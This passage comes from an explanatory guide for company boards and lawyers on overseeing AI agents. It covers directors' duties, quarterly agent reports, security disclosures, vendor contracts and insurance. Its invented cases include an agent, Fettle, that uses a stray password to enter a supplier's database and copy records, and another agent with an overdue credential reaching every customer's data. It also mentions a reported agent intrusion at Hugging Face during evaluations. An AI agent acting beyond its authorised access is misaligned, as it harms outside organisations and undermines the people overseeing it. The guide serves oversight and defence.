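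Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the shareholders said the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The Court of Chancery let the case continue in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

Brackwater's directors would risk the first kind of claim if they had never asked about agents. They would risk the second if they had read that a copy of Fettle used a stray password in three of ten test runs, and had then let managers restart Fettle unchanged.

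Such claims rarely succeed. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, and the charters of most large Delaware companies protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Because the shareholders sue on the company's behalf, before they can question any witnesses they must normally ask the board to bring the case or give specific reasons why the board could not decide fairly.

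Shareholders depend on the company's records, which Delaware law lets them inspect. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited this right to formal records, such as minutes and papers sent to the board. The court in the Blue Bell case inferred from the minutes that the directors had not discussed food safety. A director who asks a hard question about an agent should make sure the minutes record the question and what management promised to do.

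Executives have a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings upwards. Shareholders could therefore sue a security chief who knew that nobody could stop an agent and deliberately kept this from the board.

### How cyber claims have fared

Shareholders have so far lost the main oversight cases about cybersecurity. After hackers accessed the records of up to 500 million Marriott guests, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim in 2021, partly because the directors had received regular briefings.

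The SolarWinds case was harder to defend. Attackers had hidden malicious code in software that the company sent to as many as 18,000 customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but according to the complaint, the full board had not discussed it for more than two years before the attack was discovered. The court thought poorly of the board's inaction but dismissed the case in 2022 because it did not amount to bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision a year later.

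These dismissals may protect directors less when the company's own agent causes the harm. In the SolarWinds case, the judge gave weight to the fact that outside criminals, not the company, had broken the law. Oversight claims are stronger when directors knowingly let their own company break the law, although an agent's unintended entry into a supplier's database may not count as breaking the law. Akin cited no oversight ruling about AI in March 2026.

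The law firm Akin thinks even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting system for AI because the technology is changing so quickly. Law firms have an interest in saying this, and the SolarWinds decision suggests the legal minimum is low. A board that receives a report on agents every quarter, discusses it and follows up is probably well above that minimum. Its main reason for wanting a good report should be to prevent harm to the company and others.

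### European duties and investors' votes

A European board can break cybersecurity rules without acting in bad faith. Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires management bodies to take training, approve their organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. EU countries must also make it possible to hold directors liable for breaches of the rules, though the details depend on national law.

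The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The organisation pays this fine, not its directors, but as a last resort authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive.

Shareholders can vote against directors without proving anything in court. Many follow the advice of firms such as Glass Lewis, which in its 2026 guidelines asks companies that use AI to explain the board's role in overseeing it, according to Akin. Under a policy it introduced in 2025, Glass Lewis generally doesn't oppose directors over AI unless poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. If it has, Glass Lewis looks at which directors were responsible and how they reacted. Glass Lewis has said it will stop issuing standard recommendations in 2027, so companies will have to look more closely at their large shareholders'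 voting policies.

### What the directors' handbook asks for

The most detailed guidance for American boards is the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, which the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) wrote with the Internet Security Alliance, a group led by corporate security chiefs. The fifth edition, which came out in April 2026, is a good guide to cybersecurity in general but has little on misconduct by a company's own agents.

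NACD wants a senior executive to be responsible for the incident response plan and the board to review it every year. Written thresholds should determine when managers brief the directors. The handbook lists questions for directors to ask, with sample answers. One answer gives an average detection time of under two hours and a 24-hour target for containing incidents on critical assets. Nearly all the sample answers are reassuring, and a manager could easily learn to give similar ones, so directors should ask to see the records that support the answers they receive.

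In this part of the handbook, AI is either the attacker's tool or the attacker's target. The examples include convincing fake messages, malicious code and poisoned data. Brackwater could prepare for all of them and still have no plan for Fettle entering Pellan's database.

Gregory Touhill, who directs the CERT cybersecurity division at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer in his discussion guide on AI. He suggests asking how the company ensures that agents can reach only authorised data, and how it tests this. Directors might also ask whether insurance covers harm an AI system does outside the company, and what happens to the business if the system fails. These questions would have been useful to Brackwater's board before the incident.

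NACD also wants managers to express cyber risk as probable financial losses and compare these with the loss the board is willing to accept. Touhill's sample board report has targets such as these:

- more than 98 percent of critical assets require a second proof of identity at login
- fewer than 5 percent of critical flaws are over 30 days old
- fewer than 2 percent of staff click on a fake phishing email

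None of the sample figures is about agents. Touhill proposes a two-page memo with a dashboard at every board meeting, a half-hour session each quarter, and a one-page update within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is material. That update could come too late for an agent's misconduct, because the 24 hours start only when the company decides the incident is material. Brackwater might never decide that 4,000 maintenance records were material to its investors, even though Pellan was already demanding answers by telephone.

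The handbook is less reliable on directors' liability. It cites the SolarWinds case as evidence that Delaware courts are expanding that liability, but the shareholders who sued the directors lost. The case does support the handbook's point that cybersecurity can be critical to a company's survival.

### A one-page quarterly report on agents

Many boards lack useful information on AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of American public companies. A Spanish article on the survey, OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, reports that 82 percent of directors either received no information linking AI's results and risks to business performance or rated what they received as fair or poor.

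A company could add one page on agents to its existing security report. The entries below are invented for Brackwater's first quarter of 2027. An exception is temporary written permission for an agent not to follow a company rule.

| Figure | Brackwater's entry | What it can hide | What a director can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and owners | 24 agents, up from 18; 22 have an owner | Agents that nobody listed, including those inside purchased software | How many unlisted agents did an independent search find? |
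| Access to critical systems | 7 agents can change critical records; 3 can enter suppliers' systems | Credentials that open more than their owners think | Did someone try the credentials, or only read the settings? |
| Out-of-scope actions | 9, one of which reached another company | Actions that the monitoring missed | How many staged breaches did the monitoring catch? |
| Time to stop | Median of 4 minutes from the order; 19 agents tested | The slowest agent, the 5 untested agents and the delay before the order | What was the longest time from the alert to the agent's last action? |
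| Overdue fixes | 3 of 17; the oldest is 62 days late | Deadlines that managers moved, and fixes that nobody tested | How many deadlines moved this quarter, and who approved that? |
| Exceptions | 4 | Temporary permissions that became permanent, and breaches for which nobody sought permission | When does each exception end, and who signed it? |

The number of agents can grow quickly. *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that staff across a company can now build them. A rise from 18 to 24 could mean that Brackwater built six agents or that it found six old ones missing from its inventory. The second explanation would mean that the inventory is now more complete but that earlier counts were too low.

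Directors can easily mistake better monitoring for more misconduct, because both raise the number of out-of-scope actions reported. Suppose Brackwater's engineers stage breaches with test agents. Last quarter, the monitoring caught three in ten staged breaches and the company reported five real ones. This quarter, it caught six in ten and the company reported nine. If the monitoring catches real breaches at the same rate as staged ones, there were about 17 last quarter and 15 this quarter. Reported misconduct nearly doubled, while actual misconduct probably stayed about the same. The estimate is rough, since staged breaches may be easier to catch. But a board that criticises managers whenever the reported number rises gives them a reason not to improve the monitoring.

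The exceptions row can also mislead. Harbor's credential at Ferncliff was months overdue, but it would not have appeared in the row because nobody had asked for an exception. Somebody should therefore check the live systems against the rules, as well as count the exceptions on file.

Below the figures, the security chief should write a few sentences about the quarter's worst near miss and what the company still doesn't know. NACD advises directors to ask what managers are leaving out of their reports and to make clear that they won't punish anyone for raising a problem.

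### Decisions reserved to directors

Managers should decide most questions about individual agents. The board should keep three decisions for itself: how much risk to accept, which systems agents may not touch, and which incidents directors must hear about the same day.

#### Risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that a company will accept in pursuit of its goals. NACD recommends stating it in financial terms, but an agent may cause losses that mostly fall on other people. Fettle's entry might cost Brackwater little, while Pellan has to investigate and warn its customers. The board therefore needs some limits that do not depend on the company's own losses, for example:

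- No agent may commit the company to spending more than $5,000 without a person's approval.
- Staff must be able to stop any agent within 15 minutes of an alert.
- Managers must report to the board every unauthorised entry by an agent into another organisation's system.

Many boards want faster adoption. Gartner (2025) found that 71 percent of boards want their companies to take more technology risk. A&O Shearman warns that moving too slowly is one of the biggest risks, and advises companies to avoid governance they don't have the staff to carry out. These are good reasons to set few limits, but managers who hear only that the board wants more risk will have to guess which risks it means.

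#### Systems closed to agents

The board should approve a short list of systems that no agent may enter or change. Brackwater's list might include its warehouse temperature controls, its bank payments, its backups and its logs of agent activity. PocketOS lost its backups along with its live database, and an agent that can alter its own logs can hide its mistakes.

Managers could ask the board to open one of these systems to agents, but they should bring test results as well as a business case. Directors should also ask for evidence that agents' credentials fail on the closed systems, since a written ban would not have stopped Fettle. The list should stay short, because a board that oversees access to 50 systems would be doing the managers' job.

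#### Same-day calls

Someone should telephone the board's chair, or a named deputy, on the same day if:

1. an agent has entered another organisation's system without permission
2. an agent has endangered anyone's safety
3. staff cannot stop an agent within the board's time limit
4. a regulator or the police ask about an agent's conduct
5. managers want to restart an agent over the security chief's objection

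If the news comes late at night and nobody is in danger, the call can wait until early morning. Brackwater learned of Fettle's entry at 21:40 on Saturday, so the chair would have known by Sunday morning, well before Pellan called at 17:00. The chair decides whether to convene the other directors. They can ask whether the agent has stopped and whom the company has told, but should leave the response to the managers.

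According to OKdiario, 44 percent of the directors in PwC's survey said their boards had clarified the rules for escalating serious cyber incidents in the past year. Some of the other boards may already have had clear rules. Even clear rules for cyberattacks, though, may not cover an AI agent that uses a valid password.

### Which committee should oversee agents

According to figures from the accounting firm EY in the NACD handbook, 78 percent of large companies assign cybersecurity to the audit committee. Boards are less consistent in how they oversee AI. In a survey of bank boards, Bank Director (2026) found that almost half discussed AI risks at the full board, while 21 percent said the board did not oversee them at all. Those boards have reason to worry about *Caremark*, because a complete lack of oversight is the easiest breach to prove.

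The audit committee could oversee AI agents, since it already checks whether controls work and meets auditors without managers in the room. But its members may have little time left after reviewing the accounts, and may know more about accounting than software. A technology committee would understand agents better, but if it also promotes new systems, it may be slow to see their faults. Risk committees are a natural choice in banks, though many smaller companies don't have one. Giving the work to the full board would involve every director, but the board may have little time for it alongside its other business.

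For most companies, the audit committee is probably the best one to examine the quarterly page in detail, while the full board makes the three reserved decisions. A company whose agents control machinery might prefer its safety committee. Legally, the choice of committee probably matters less than whether the committee does the work and reports to the board.

### Whether a director needs AI expertise

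In PwC's survey, 71 percent of directors said their boards needed stronger AI skills, but only 27 percent considered specialised expertise, such as knowledge of AI or cybersecurity, very important in choosing the next director. By comparison, 81 percent considered fitting in with the board's culture very important. In Bank Director's survey, 21 percent of respondents said their bank's board had a director with AI expertise.

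Akin suggests that boards consider requiring at least one member of the responsible committee to have AI experience. An expert could notice, for instance, that the reported stopping times leave out five untested agents. But the other directors may then leave the subject to that one person, an objection NACD raises about cyber experts. AI expertise also goes out of date quickly, and someone who knows how to build models may know little about credentials and logs.

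A company could instead hire an adviser who reads the quarterly page, attends the discussion and has no part in selling or running the agents. This would cost a company like Ferncliff much less than a new director. Every director should still learn enough to understand the six figures, which might take an afternoon.

### Management's summaries or independent evidence

Managers know the business and can explain what a figure means. Raw logs would overwhelm most directors, and a single alarming example may be unrepresentative. But managers also choose what goes into a summary, often of their own work. NACD recommends that the security chief and general counsel report directly to the board, and that directors check what managers tell them against outside sources.

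In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not apply to ordinary deployers. Deployers could still pair a board committee with an outside auditor, which would give the committee a source of information that doesn't report to management.

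The auditor's instructions should be to sample credentials from the live systems, because an auditor who checked only those on Ferncliff's list would have missed Harbor's.

METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, also assessed agents inside AI developers in 2026. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators' account of the agents' motives differed from OpenAI's, and a board that had heard only from managers would have missed the difference. But the investigators worked under time and confidentiality limits. Before relying on any outside review, a board should ask who chose the evidence, who paid and what the company could delete.

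Internal auditors are cheaper, but many are not ready. In a survey of 213 internal audit leaders, only 28 percent were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). AuditBoard, which ran the survey, sells software to internal audit teams.

Most boards can combine the two kinds of evidence with little extra work. Managers write the quarterly page, and twice a year the committee's chair picks one agent from it without warning. Someone outside that agent's team then brings the committee the full record of the agent's last stop test, with logs from the systems the agent uses. If the record contradicts the page, the committee should order a wider check.

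### What directors say about their own oversight

In June 2026, BDO surveyed more than 200 directors of US companies across many industries. *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) reports that 80 percent said their board had a clear governance framework for overseeing AI adoption and cybersecurity risk. Nearly half thought board members needed cybersecurity expertise.

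In *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, Jaeger (2026) reports that the directors also expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their greatest challenge. A board can have a clear framework for a technology it struggles to follow, but that framework may be out of date.

Internal auditors were much less positive in AuditBoard's survey, in which 63 percent of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. The surveys are not directly comparable. AuditBoard questioned people around the world and published its results in November 2025, and some companies may have written a framework since. Directors and auditors may also mean different things by "framework". Even so, the gap is too large for sampling error to explain, and auditors are more likely than directors to have looked for a written framework.

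Small differences in wording also change the results. NACD found that AI was a routine agenda item for 62 percent of public company boards in 2025. Later that year, the consulting firm Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide. Its report, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), put the share discussing it at every meeting at 26 percent. Protiviti also found that organisations with high returns on AI discussed it more often. This suggests that board attention helps, but directors may simply spend more time on AI when it is already making money.

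Directors are paying attention to AI. In a survey of 132 public company directors, 65 percent put AI among their top five business issues, compared with 43 percent for cybersecurity, according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026). But the time they spend on AI may go to investment and competition. These figures don't measure whether a board knows how many agents the company has or how long it would take to stop them.

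A more basic reason to treat directors' confidence as weak evidence is that they are judging their own work, mostly with information from the managers they supervise. If a warning never reaches the board, directors have no reason to feel less confident. BDO also asked its questions in June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, when few directors had reason to imagine their own company's software breaking into another company's systems. A board that wants better evidence could ask the security chief, without notice, how many agents can enter another company's systems, and note how long the answer takes.

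## Checking what the company says about its AI security

A company may already have told its customers that none of its AI agents can enter other companies' systems, even though its security chief would need a day to count the ones that can. Different people write a company's security representations, the statements about security on which outsiders may rely. Salespeople fill in customers' questionnaires, the marketing department writes the website, and lawyers draft the annual report. The engineer who knows what the agents can do may never read any of these.

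### Where companies describe their security

Regulation S-K sets out what American listed companies must tell investors. Item 106, which the SEC added in 2023, requires a company to describe in its annual report how it manages material cybersecurity risks, including those from its suppliers. The company must also describe the board's oversight and say which managers are responsible and what expertise they have. Item 106 doesn't mention AI, but a company whose agents can reach important systems may need to cover those agents. A separate section of the annual report lists the company's risk factors, the main things that could go wrong.

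According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026), the SEC had not withdrawn its 2023 rules as of January 2026, but it had just asked for ideas on how companies could disclose less. A listed company should therefore check the current text of the rules.

The statements in the table are invented. A SOC 2 report, in the sixth row, is an accountant's report on a service company's controls.

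| Where | Who relies on it | Example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, Item 106 | Investors | "We assess every AI agent before deployment" | The assessment began after the oldest agents went live |
| Annual report, risk factors | Investors | "An agent could exceed its authority" | One already has |
| Website | Customers and investors | "Our agents cannot access customer data without human approval" | The agents gained new permissions after someone wrote it |
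| Sales questionnaire | A possible customer | "Yes, we can shut down any agent immediately" | A salesperson copied last year's answer |
| Contract | A customer or supplier | "We will report unauthorised access within 24 hours" | Nobody told the on-call engineers |
| SOC 2 report | Customers and their auditors | "Service credentials expire every 90 days" | The accountant worked from an incomplete list |
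| Insurance application | The insurer | "All remote access requires a second proof of identity" | Agents log in with a key alone |
| Advertising and earnings calls | Consumers and investors | "Our support is fully autonomous" | Staff approve every reply |

Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, has also seen the problem in managers' commentary on results. In a guest post on The D&O Diary, she warns against crediting AI for higher profit margins without a clear basis, and against announcing AI plans that don't fit the company's budget, staff or vendor contracts.

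### Overstated safeguards and "hypothetical" risks

Some statements describe safeguards that a company doesn't have. For example, Ferncliff had a policy of replacing credentials every ninety days, but Harbor's credentials still worked after eight months.

Some companies describe a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that, among other things, it had called cyber risks hypothetical while knowing of two intrusions in which attackers took gigabytes of data. Two of the five commissioners dissented, accusing the agency of judging with hindsight, so today's SEC might not bring the same case, but investors can still sue. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook's shareholders sue over the company's warning that outsiders might misuse its data, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done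 so.

Companies can exaggerate what their AI agents do, or use agents in important work without disclosing the risks. *Agent Washing* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, uses the term in its title for both. The firm thinks marketers are tempted to use the word "agent" because it can mean anything from a chatbot that calls one other program to a system that plans and acts across a whole company.

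A company may exaggerate in opposite directions, telling investors that its support agent works autonomously and telling customers that a person approves everything the agent does. Either statement could pass a quick check by someone who hasn't seen the other.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

SolarWinds, whose directors defeated the shareholders' lawsuit described earlier, also had to defend what it told customers. A "Security Statement" on its website described how it limited employees' access, enforced password rules, monitored its network and developed software securely. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The agency had never charged a security chief individually over alleged cybersecurity violations, according to Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*. Their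 law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had filed a brief for business groups supporting part of SolarWinds' defence.

The SEC relied heavily on the company's internal documents. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer called the remote access system "not very secure". In slides that year, Brown described critical assets as being in a "very vulnerable state", and a year later he called access to critical systems "inappropriate". The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds gave employees administrator access largely indiscriminately. An outside researcher had told the company that one of its server passwords, "solarwinds123", was publicly available.

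In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement continue. SolarWinds had argued that it wrote the statement for customers, not investors, but he rejected this because investors can also rely on a public website. Security was especially important to the company's customers, so he thought the alleged weaknesses in access control were "undeniably material".

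He dismissed the other claims for different reasons:

- Press releases, blog posts and podcasts: these were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.
- Risk factors: SolarWinds had described its dangers in stark terms, and it did not yet know that two earlier incidents were part of a larger attack.
- Announcements of the breach: the company had made the first within two days of learning about the attack and had given investors the bad news plainly.
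- Accounting controls: the law on these covers financial accounting, not passwords and other cybersecurity measures.
- Disclosure controls: misclassifying two incidents did not show that the company's system for escalating them was defective.

At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Nobody ever proved that the Security Statement was false. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case for good. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) does not explain what changed, as McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out. In the stipulation, the defendants gave up any claim to recover their legal costs from the government. The SEC's public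 notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), adds that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

The dismissal therefore gives other companies limited reassurance. It did not overturn the 2024 ruling, although a ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. SolarWinds had also agreed in 2022 to a $26 million settlement with investors who sued over similar matters. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* warns that security chiefs, like other executives, may be liable for specific and materially misleading statements about security.

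Ferncliff's position resembles the one the SEC alleged, except that nobody at Ferncliff knew Harbor's credential was overdue. This difference is important because Judge Engelmayer relied on evidence that Brown knew about the weaknesses. It disappears once someone at Ferncliff learns that the credential is overdue and leaves the policy unchanged.

### Other cases on AI and security claims

Several recent cases concern supposedly automatic products that relied on human workers. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed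 purchases when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

Investors have also sued companies over what they say about AI. WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites a case in which the court held that investors could sue GigaCloud over its claim that its logistics tools used AI. The law firm also warns private companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims.

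The FTC has done so over both AI and security. In 2025 it ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about a tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company had advertised as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. That year it also required GoDaddy, which hosts websites, to set up a proper security programme because it had allegedly misled customers about its protections. In December 2025 it acted against Illuminate Education, a school software company that had promised to protect pupils' data. A hacker had got in with the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. None of these cases involved a misbehaving agent, but Illuminate's forgotten login, which contradicted its public promise, closely resembles Ferncliff's problem.

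The SEC's examiners also planned to review the accuracy of firms' claims about AI, according to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) reports that they planned to assess whether firms had adequate policies for supervising the use of AI.

Donohue presents this as a warning to listed companies in general, which is a bit too broad. The examiners inspect investment advisers, funds, brokers and similar firms, and would not visit Ferncliff or Brackwater. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025) is also a staff document without legal force. It covered the year ending 30 September 2026, as Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) explains, so a regulated firm should look for the current priorities. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer,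 is probably right about the SEC's general direction. She told Bloomberg Government that the agency seemed to be retreating from auditing companies' cybersecurity, but not from enforcing accurate disclosure.

### A joint review by engineers and lawyers

WilmerHale recommends a coordinated technical and legal review of every public statement about AI, from marketing material to earnings calls. It doesn't describe the steps, but a company could use these six:

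1. Collect the statements. One person gathers everything in the table above, including standard answers that salespeople keep in their own files, and notes who wrote each one and when.
2. Break each statement into claims that somebody could test. Words such as "all", "never", "cannot" and "immediately" deserve attention first, because one exception makes them false.
3. Have an engineer attach dated evidence to each claim, such as a test result, a log or a system setting. A policy is evidence only that the company wrote a policy.
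4. Have a lawyer judge what an ordinary reader would take from the whole statement. The reader may be a hotel manager who doesn't know what a service credential is.
5. Correct the statement, or withdraw it until the evidence exists. If the evidence shows a dangerous gap, repair the system too.
6. Repeat the review after any incident or change of model, and whenever an agent gets new tools or permissions.

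The company should agree on what its terms mean before it checks its statements. Debevoise & Plimpton advise distinguishing ordinary automation, tools that generate text, assistants that use other software, and real agents that plan or act. Otherwise an engineer and a salesperson could both approve a sentence about "our agents" while meaning different products. Donohue would also list pilots, internal tools, vendors' tools and products for customers separately, which makes it harder to advertise a small trial as a finished service.

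An engineer's note that a claim is false, like the findings of an exercise, can count against a company that doesn't act on it. Whoever wrote the claim should therefore have a deadline for correcting it, because an old PDF can keep circulating among customers long after the website has been corrected.

Three sentences show how the review works.

#### "Our agents cannot access customer data without human approval"

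Suppose Ferncliff publishes this on its website. A reader would understand at least four claims:

- "Our agents" covers every agent, including those inside purchased software.
- "Cannot" means that something blocks the agent, and not merely that someone told it to ask.
- "Access" includes reading data as well as changing it.
- "Without human approval" means that a person looks at each request beforehand and can refuse it.

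The engineer checks Harbor first, which takes only a few minutes. Harbor looks up customers' data for every ticket without anyone's approval. It also corrects typos in guests' names on its own, and its credential gives it access to every hotel's records.

Whoever wrote the sentence probably meant that an employee checks Harbor's draft replies before they go out. But the lawyer concludes that a hotel manager would take it to mean that no software reads guests' names until a person agrees. Ferncliff should therefore replace the sentence with something like "Our support agent reads customer records to draft replies and can make minor corrections without a person's approval."

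That statement is less attractive, and the sales team may object. Ferncliff could improve it honestly by restricting what Harbor's credential can access. Once a test shows that Harbor can't open a second hotel's records, the company could add that the agent can access only the data of the customer who sent the ticket.

A company that requires approval still has to prove it. Government guidance on AI agents recommends independent monitoring that compares agents' reports with system logs, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If the database recorded 1,000 accesses last week and the approval tool recorded 940 approvals, the engineer has to explain the other 60. Approval speed also matters, because someone who approved 200 requests in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and probably didn't read them.

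#### "We can shut down any of our AI agents immediately"

A Brackwater salesperson writes this in a customer's questionnaire. The company's quarterly report lists 24 agents, of which staff have tested 19, with a median stopping time of four minutes. The report therefore doesn't support "any", because five agents are untested, and "immediately" is wrong for most of the tested agents.

"Shut down" is also ambiguous. The engineer checks whether the tests covered each agent's queued work and credentials, or only the program itself. The lawyer thinks a customer with frozen food in Brackwater's warehouses would expect a response within seconds, even on a Saturday night.

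Brackwater should withdraw the answer and test the remaining agents. If the results are good, it could write, "In March 2027 we tested all 24 agents, and each stopped within 12 minutes of the order." The customer can decide whether 12 minutes is fast enough. The date keeps the sentence accurate after conditions change, although Brackwater shouldn't keep sending it out after replacing half of its agents.

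#### "Our AI agents could gain unauthorised access to other companies' systems"

Suppose Brackwater is a listed company and this sentence is one of its risk factors. The sentence was fine until Fettle entered Pellan's database. After that, it was still literally true, but a reader might think nothing of the kind had happened.

The engineer attaches the incident record, and the lawyer then decides whether the incident is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it. An incident that cost Brackwater little may not be material. Judge Engelmayer didn't expect SolarWinds to disclose the significance of incidents it had not yet understood, but Brackwater knew by Tuesday what Fettle had done. Michelle Reed of the law firm Paul Hastings told Bloomberg Government that companies should record how they assessed an incident's materiality before a regulator asks.

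Correcting the risk factor takes little work and is safer than arguing later over the word "could". Brackwater might write, "One of our AI agents has entered a supplier's system without authorisation and copied about 4,000 records. Similar events could be more costly." The correction doesn't replace any separate duty to file a notice about the incident.

A listed company without such a risk factor should ask the same questions about the omission. Vorys expects boards that haven't treated advanced AI as a material risk to face questions about it after the next incident.

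### Promises from vendors

A company often bases its statements on what vendors have told it. If Ferncliff bought its support agent and repeated the vendor's claim that the agent runs in isolation, the hotels would be relying on a claim for which Ferncliff had no evidence of its own. The joint review should therefore also cover statements the company receives from vendors.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, Saul Ewing lawyer Kohel argues that standard security questionnaires and SOC 2 reports are poorly suited to systems that can find unknown flaws or get around controls. Kohel would ask how a vendor separates its test environments from outside networks, which outgoing connections it allows, and how it detects and stops a misbehaving agent. WilmerHale adds that a model's behaviour can drift after the model passes an audit. Vendors may also add AI features partway through a contract that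 does not cover them.

The table combines the two firms' suggestions with some more specific wording.

| Subject | A vendor's usual promise | What it leaves open | A better term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "We rigorously test our models" | Which version, with which tools and permissions | Test results for the version the customer uses, and notice before any material change of model |
| Isolation | "Our agents run in a secure sandbox" | Whether the sandbox can reach the internet | A list of permitted outgoing connections, with dated proof that others fail |
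| Incident notice | "We will notify you promptly" | What counts as an incident and when the clock starts | Notice within 24 hours of detecting an escape, unexpected network access or misuse of a credential |
| AI features | "We continually improve our service" | Whether an update adds an agent | Disclosure of all AI features, at signing and afterwards |
| Liability | "Our liability is limited to 12 months' fees" | Who pays for harm to other companies | A higher limit for an agent's unauthorised acts, and a clear rule on outsiders' losses |

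The liability limit can matter more than all the promises above it. If Ferncliff pays $1,500 a month for an agent and the limit is 12 months' fees, the vendor would owe at most $18,000, even if it had broken every promise in the contract. If the agent altered 19 hotels' data and the investigation and repairs cost $100,000, Ferncliff would have to pay the remaining $82,000 itself.

Kohel suggests a notice period of 24 to 48 hours. Ferncliff should compare this with what it has promised its own customers. If it has promised to tell the hotels about an incident within 24 hours, a vendor that has 48 hours to notify Ferncliff can make it break that promise before it knows about the incident. Covington recommends that contracts also require vendors to disclose and fix security flaws by set deadlines, with shorter deadlines for more serious flaws.

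A customer usually benefits more from limits on the agent it has installed than from a vendor's promises about its laboratory. Those promises mostly protect the companies that the vendor's agents might attack. Customers may be tempted to demand only such promises because the intrusions of summer 2026 arose in evaluations, as Lowenstein Sandler also notes.

Small customers have little bargaining power, and a large AI vendor may refuse every change they request. Ferncliff could still limit the agent's credential and outgoing connections itself. It should also write "our vendor states that" before any claim it can't check, or leave the claim out.

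### Insurance

A company also describes its security to its insurer, and it can lose its policy if an answer is wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers said that only the firewall had this protection, not the attacked server. Travelers asked the court for rescission, which cancels a policy as though it had never existed. The company agreed within weeks and was left without cover.

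The case set no precedent because the two sides settled, but insurers in many American states can still rescind a policy over an important false answer, even if nobody meant to deceive them. British law is more lenient when a business makes an honest mistake. Under the Insurance Act 2015, the insurer can generally cancel the policy only if it would not have sold it on any terms. Otherwise, it may reduce the payment.

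Agents make some familiar questions on insurance applications harder to answer. For example, an insurer may ask whether all remote access requires a second proof of identity. Someone thinking only of employees may tick "yes", even though an agent that logs in with a stored key gives no second proof. It is safer to tick "no", or to attach a note explaining how agents log in and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it accepts this. The company should check its answers again at each renewal, because a company that had two agents last year may have 24 now.

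Even if the application is correct, the policy may not cover an agent's misconduct, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI outright. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, that would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI. An exclusion for "generative AI" could well apply to Fettle, since a generative model chooses Fettle's steps.

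Other policies are silent, neither covering AI nor excluding it. Companies may assume that silence means cover, but each policy has its own conditions. Fettle could fall between three of them:

- Cyber insurance often requires unauthorised access to the insured company's own systems, and Fettle entered Pellan's.
- Professional liability insurance usually covers mistakes in services to clients, and Pellan is a supplier.
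- General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to physical property, and often excludes lost or exposed data.

Insurance policies were similarly unclear about cyberattacks, and in 2020 Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers to state clearly whether they covered cyberattacks. Until policies are as clear about AI, a company should ask its broker about a specific event. Kohel recommends checking whether cyber and technology liability policies cover losses from autonomous behaviour and damage to other companies' systems. Brackwater could describe Fettle's entry into Pellan's database in one paragraph and ask the insurer which policy would pay for Pellan's investigation. A written answer is much more useful than a broker's general assurance that the company is "covered for AI".

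### Whether detailed statements are safer than vague ones

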